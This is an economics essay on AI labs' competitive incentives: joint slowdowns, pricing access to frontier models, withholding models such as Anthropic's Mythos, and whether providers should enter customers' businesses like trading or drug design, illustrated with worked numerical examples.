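Sellers can keep prices high together because they can punish a price cut later. In a research race, later punishment may be impossible if the firm that breaks the agreement gets permanently ahead. Research is also harder to observe than a public price list. Amodei proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this at once. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators are meant to check safety practices, but they could also make it harder to hide a large training run.

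Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to do less research resembles a cartel. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

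Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's slowdown. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or hoped it would lead to a joint slowdown and lower costs for everyone, but one morning's trading isn't enough evidence to tell which.

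A lab may also refuse to stop because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. RogerDearnaley gave an example where superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. With three equal contestants, the overall chance is about 67% if Anthropic stays in the race and 60% if it leaves. But every lab can believe it is the safer one, in which case none stops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. In the contest model, adding a third firm raises total spending from $450 billion to $600 billion, which could make the outcome less safe whoever wins.

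An agreement between American labs would also leave out their Chinese competitors. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, the labs can't slow down by much more than that without losing it. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

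## Selling access, keeping the best model, or entering the customers' businesses

A provider with the best model can earn money from it in three ways. It can sell access to the model. It can keep the model for its own research and sell customers a weaker one. Or it can use the model to enter its customers' businesses, such as trading shares or developing drugs.

### What a leader gives up by keeping its best model

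Suppose an hour of chip time costs $2, and rivals sell access to their best model at cost. If that model does $10 worth of work in an hour, their customers gain $8. If the leader's best model does $30 worth of work in the same time, the leader can charge up to $22, because customers still gain $8.

| What the leader sells | Work done in an hour | Highest price | Earned above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
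| Its best model | $30 | $22 | $20 |
| An older model, still better than the rivals' | $20 | $12 | $10 |
| An older model, no better than the rivals' | $10 | $2 | $0 |

A provider that keeps its best model to itself can still earn half as much from customers as it would by selling that model if its lead is long, but it loses its whole markup if its lead is short.

A provider that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales, but rivals can't distil the model or use it for their own research. The provider also avoids the work of preparing a release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, says that a lab has to build filters against misuse, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All of this slows its research. Patel expects labs to release less as progress speeds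 up, because reaching superintelligence first would bring in far more money than a few extra months of sales.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a long lead should sell its best models at a high markup. A company with a narrow lead, like OpenAI or Anthropic, may do better to keep its best model to itself and build products that competitors can't build yet. It would give up the $20 an hour in our example, but it would lose that anyway once rivals caught up, and a popular product might last longer. The article concedes that the move would probably destroy the company's API revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea and said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

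Private use of a new model seems valuable. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, head of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, who called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He added that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months, but the company still released Astra.

In August 2026, Anthropic had a model it didn't plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell, and this model was a smaller improvement than Mythos had been. The unreleased model is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was holding one back to get ahead.

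By November, fear of misuse had become a stronger reason to withhold models. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it safe to release their companies' most capable models. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and others were debating whether to train new ones at all.

Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when used to build its successor. He proposes barring labs from using a model this way until the public has had it for at least 90 days. A provider that withheld its best model then couldn't use it to build the next one, which is the main benefit of withholding it.

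### Could every provider refuse to sell?

Suppose five providers have similar models, and each would have to spend $10 million on monitoring, software and manuals before it could sell access. A single seller would earn $100 million. If two or more sold, competition would push the price of access down to the cost of serving, and each seller would lose its $10 million. All five would prefer no sales to a price war, so perhaps each could hold back and threaten to start selling if another did.

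This agreement would be much weaker than one to keep prices high, because providers that sell nothing have no shared profit to lose by cheating. Any of the five could gain $90 million by selling, and each rival would have to spend $10 million to punish it. The first seller might also keep many of its customers, as ChatGPT did after other models became as good.

Providers also need money. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, guessed in May that OpenAI or Anthropic might raise another $250 billion to $500 billion from investors, but probably not $1 trillion. We therefore expect all five to refuse to sell only if each has a more profitable use for its model or chips. Even then, each refusal would raise the price the remaining sellers could charge.

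### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of a provider withholding a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version widely on February 24, after a 24-hour safety review. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model, but the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and Anthropic feared that hackers would use it to find more.

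Stratechery also suggested two commercial reasons for not releasing Mythos widely. Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models, and a wide release would have let Chinese labs distil it, which would have weakened Anthropic's pricing power.

Scarce compute can explain a high price but not a refusal to sell. Once the partners had used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, five times the later price of Opus 5. If customers had wanted more at that price than Anthropic had the compute to serve, it could have raised the price further.

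A high price does much less to stop hackers and copiers. At $125 per million tokens, the 16 million answers in Anthropic's complaint about distillation would have cost only $4 million, assuming 2,000 tokens each. Concerns about security and copying therefore explain the refusal better than scarce compute does.

The release of Fable 5 on June 9 supports this. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos Preview, and anyone could buy it for less than half the price. Anthropic began selling to the public once it believed it could stop hackers and people trying to copy the model without turning away other customers. It had added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

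Compute was still scarce, so Anthropic rationed it by price. API customers had full access to Fable 5, but subscribers were due to lose access on June 23 unless they paid extra for what they used. Anthropic suspended the model before then because of a US export-control order, and customers got it back on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic changed its plan. From July 20, it included Fable 5 in its $100 and $200 monthly subscriptions, with tighter limits on use. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from Sol and wonders whether Anthropic would have to take chips from training to serve the extra users. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* gives the same explanation and reports that Sol performs similarly at a third of Fable's cost.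 If they are right, competition from one rival was enough to make Anthropic abandon even a partial withdrawal of Fable 5.

In April, by contrast, Anthropic had faced little pressure to sell Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model and would also offer it to only a few companies.

### Advantages that lose value when shared

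Abramovitch expects AI companies to keep some models in-house and run businesses with them, because some advantages are worth more when fewer firms have them. Trading is the main example. Suppose a model can predict from company reports which shares will rise, and a trading firm would make $1 billion a year if it alone had the model. If two firms have it, they bid against each other for the same shares.

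Abramovitch's rule is that the total value of such an advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm would make $1 billion a year, two would make $500 million between them, and ten would make $100 million. A provider that sold the model to ten trading firms and took all their profit would therefore collect $100 million a year, a tenth of what it could make by keeping the model to itself and trading on its own account.

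This rule is only approximate. In our running example, two Cournot sellers together earned about two thirds of what a monopolist would, and two Bertrand sellers earned nothing.

The provider could also get most of the $1 billion without becoming a trader, by selling exclusive access to one firm. The firm would need a contract that stopped the provider from trading on the same information or selling access to anyone else.

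Most AI work doesn't lose value in this way. A hospital benefits just as much from fixing a bug in its software when the hospital across town has fixed the same bug. Trading is also too small to support the whole AI industry. Abramovitch puts all trading firms' net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, roughly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in from customers by August 2026.

### Two markups on one job

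A provider can also gain by merging with a customer if both charge a markup. Economists call the problem of successive markups double marginalisation.

Suppose one company sells contract checks to the public and needs one AI job for each check. It has no rivals and no other costs. The elasticity of demand is 2, so it charges twice what it pays for the AI. The AI provider has no rivals either. If it raises its price by 1%, the final price also rises by 1% and it sells 2% fewer jobs, so it too charges twice its cost. Each job costs the provider $2, so the contract company pays $4 and the public pays $8.

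| Who sells | Price to the public | Checks a day | Provider earns | Contract company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, one contract company | $8 | 250 | $500 | $1,000 |
| One merged company | $4 | 1,000 | $2,000 in total | – |
| One provider, many contract companies | $4 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Many providers, one contract company | $4 | 1,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

Merging halves the price and raises total profit from $1,500 to $2,000 a day. When the contract company sets its price at $8, it ignores the $2 of profit the provider loses on every check the public no longer buys. A merged company bears that loss itself, so it charges less.

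The companies can get the same result without merging. If the provider charges $2 a job plus an access fee of just under $2,000 a day, the contract company will set its price at $4 and still make a small profit.

The last row is closer to the market for ordinary AI work in 2026, when many sellers offered similar models. In that case, a provider that takes over the contract business gains up to $2,000 a day, but the public still pays $4. The public benefits from a takeover only if it removes a second markup.

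### What customers have that a provider lacks

An AI provider might do better to charge its customers than to replace them. The owner of a shopping centre could run all the shops in it, but usually leases them to retailers, who know their trade better. The owner can still collect much of the profit as rent.

Landlords may miss little by staying out of retail because most shops have thin margins or small markets. Trading and drug development can be far more profitable than retail. Unlike a landlord with a unique site, a provider with near-identical rivals also can't charge a high price for access.

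Competition between AI providers makes entering their customers' businesses more tempting but less likely to work. Suppose an AI answer is worth $50 to a drug company, which has laboratories, trial data and experienced staff, but only $30 to a provider that starts a drug business from nothing. If the provider can charge more than $30 for the answer, it should sell. If competition holds the price to $4, entering the drug business looks better, but the drug company can then buy equally good answers from another provider, so the new business has no advantage to make up for what it lacks.

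Superintelligent AI would give a provider much of the skill it lacks to enter a customer's business, but not the data or the licences. Narayanan and Kapur observe that companies keep much of their data in established business systems, such as Salesforce's and SAP's, which AI labs mostly can't reach. A bank or a hospital also needs permission from regulators, however capable its software is.

Amodei's argument for the API applies here too. If rapid progress keeps creating new uses, a provider that worked only for itself would have to find all of them without help from customers.

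Customers may also leave if they expect their supplier to become a competitor. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding software company Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of compute. According to The Decoder, Windsurf had less than a week's notice and couldn't get enough Claude capacity from other companies.

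Anthropic gave up these sales mainly to avoid supplying a rival. But it also had its own coding product, Claude Code, so it competed with Windsurf regardless of who owned Windsurf. Other coding companies could see that they might lose access at short notice, so they had reason to keep a second supplier or, like Cursor, to train their own model. A provider that enters an industry should therefore expect to sell less to the other firms in it.

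### Providers that design drugs

Drug development suits a provider with a short lead better than trading does. A patent lasts about 20 years, while a trading advantage may disappear as soon as rivals have an equally good model.

Anthropic has taken first steps toward drug discovery. It bought Coefficient Bio, which Abramovitch thinks could help it discover drugs. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to look for proteins that could act on 14 disease-related targets, and found strong candidates for nine. Anthropic said the model made parts of the process about ten times as fast.

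Most drug candidates fail in trials, which take years, and selling a drug requires regulators' approval and a way to manufacture it. Instead of developing and selling drugs itself, Anthropic could license its candidates to drug companies. That would make it a supplier again, but of something far more valuable than tokens.

Anthropic's safeguards also put most drug companies at a disadvantage to its own researchers. When Fable 5 came out, Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry, while Anthropic's protein designers were using Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to give a few outside researchers full access for biology within weeks. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, any life-science researcher could apply. This suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to keep the drug market for itself, though its own researchers still had a head start.

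### Applications that are hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur expect providers to move mainly into business software. Companies that sell it have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave.

ChatGPT and Claude Code are early steps in this direction. The next step is AI systems that work inside a company's records, followed eventually by "digital workers" that join its teams. Narayanan and Kapur think Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first product from a major AI company to work more like an employee than a tool. After two years with every team in a company, a digital worker would know many things that nobody had written down. If replacing it would cost the company the equivalent of $5 a job, the provider could charge up to $7 a job while its rivals charged $2.

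Customers could also stay with a provider for several other reasons. The provider may store their documents and the AI's memory of past work. Staff get used to one product and may forget how to do the work without it. Some users also grow attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after they protested. When the work is hard to judge, as with writing or advice, buyers tend to stay with a supplier they trust even if switching would take little money or effort.

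But these ties may not last. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots didn't create lasting ties, and before large buyers sign a contract, they insist on being able to move their data. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to compete with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office software that companies already pay for.

Charging for results would also give both sides a reason to cheat. If a provider charges for every customer-support request it resolves, the client has a reason to put several problems into one request, and the provider has a reason to close requests it hasn't resolved.

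Superintelligent AI could make even a digital worker easier to replace, unless its provider held the only copy of the customer's files and refused to hand it over. Narayanan and Kapur therefore want governments to adopt rules that let customers take their data with them, and to do so before customers are locked in.

Michael Li, in a prize essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, compares AI providers to Hong Kong's railway company, the MTR. The MTR makes most of its profit from homes, offices and shopping centres around its stations, because the railway makes that land more valuable. Its trains earned HK$2 billion in 2018, their best year before the pandemic. Three years of earnings at that level would cover only 7% of the HK$87.9 billion that the company expected to invest between 2024 and 2026.

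Li suggests that an AI provider could similarly profit from exclusive access to a country's health or tax records. One reader objected that Li doesn't explain how those records would earn back the cost of the AI. Location also matters much less for AI than for a railway, because a building can't move to a different station but its tenants can use any provider's model. The MTR's property business depends on development rights granted by the government, and an AI provider would need a government willing to give it something equally exclusive.
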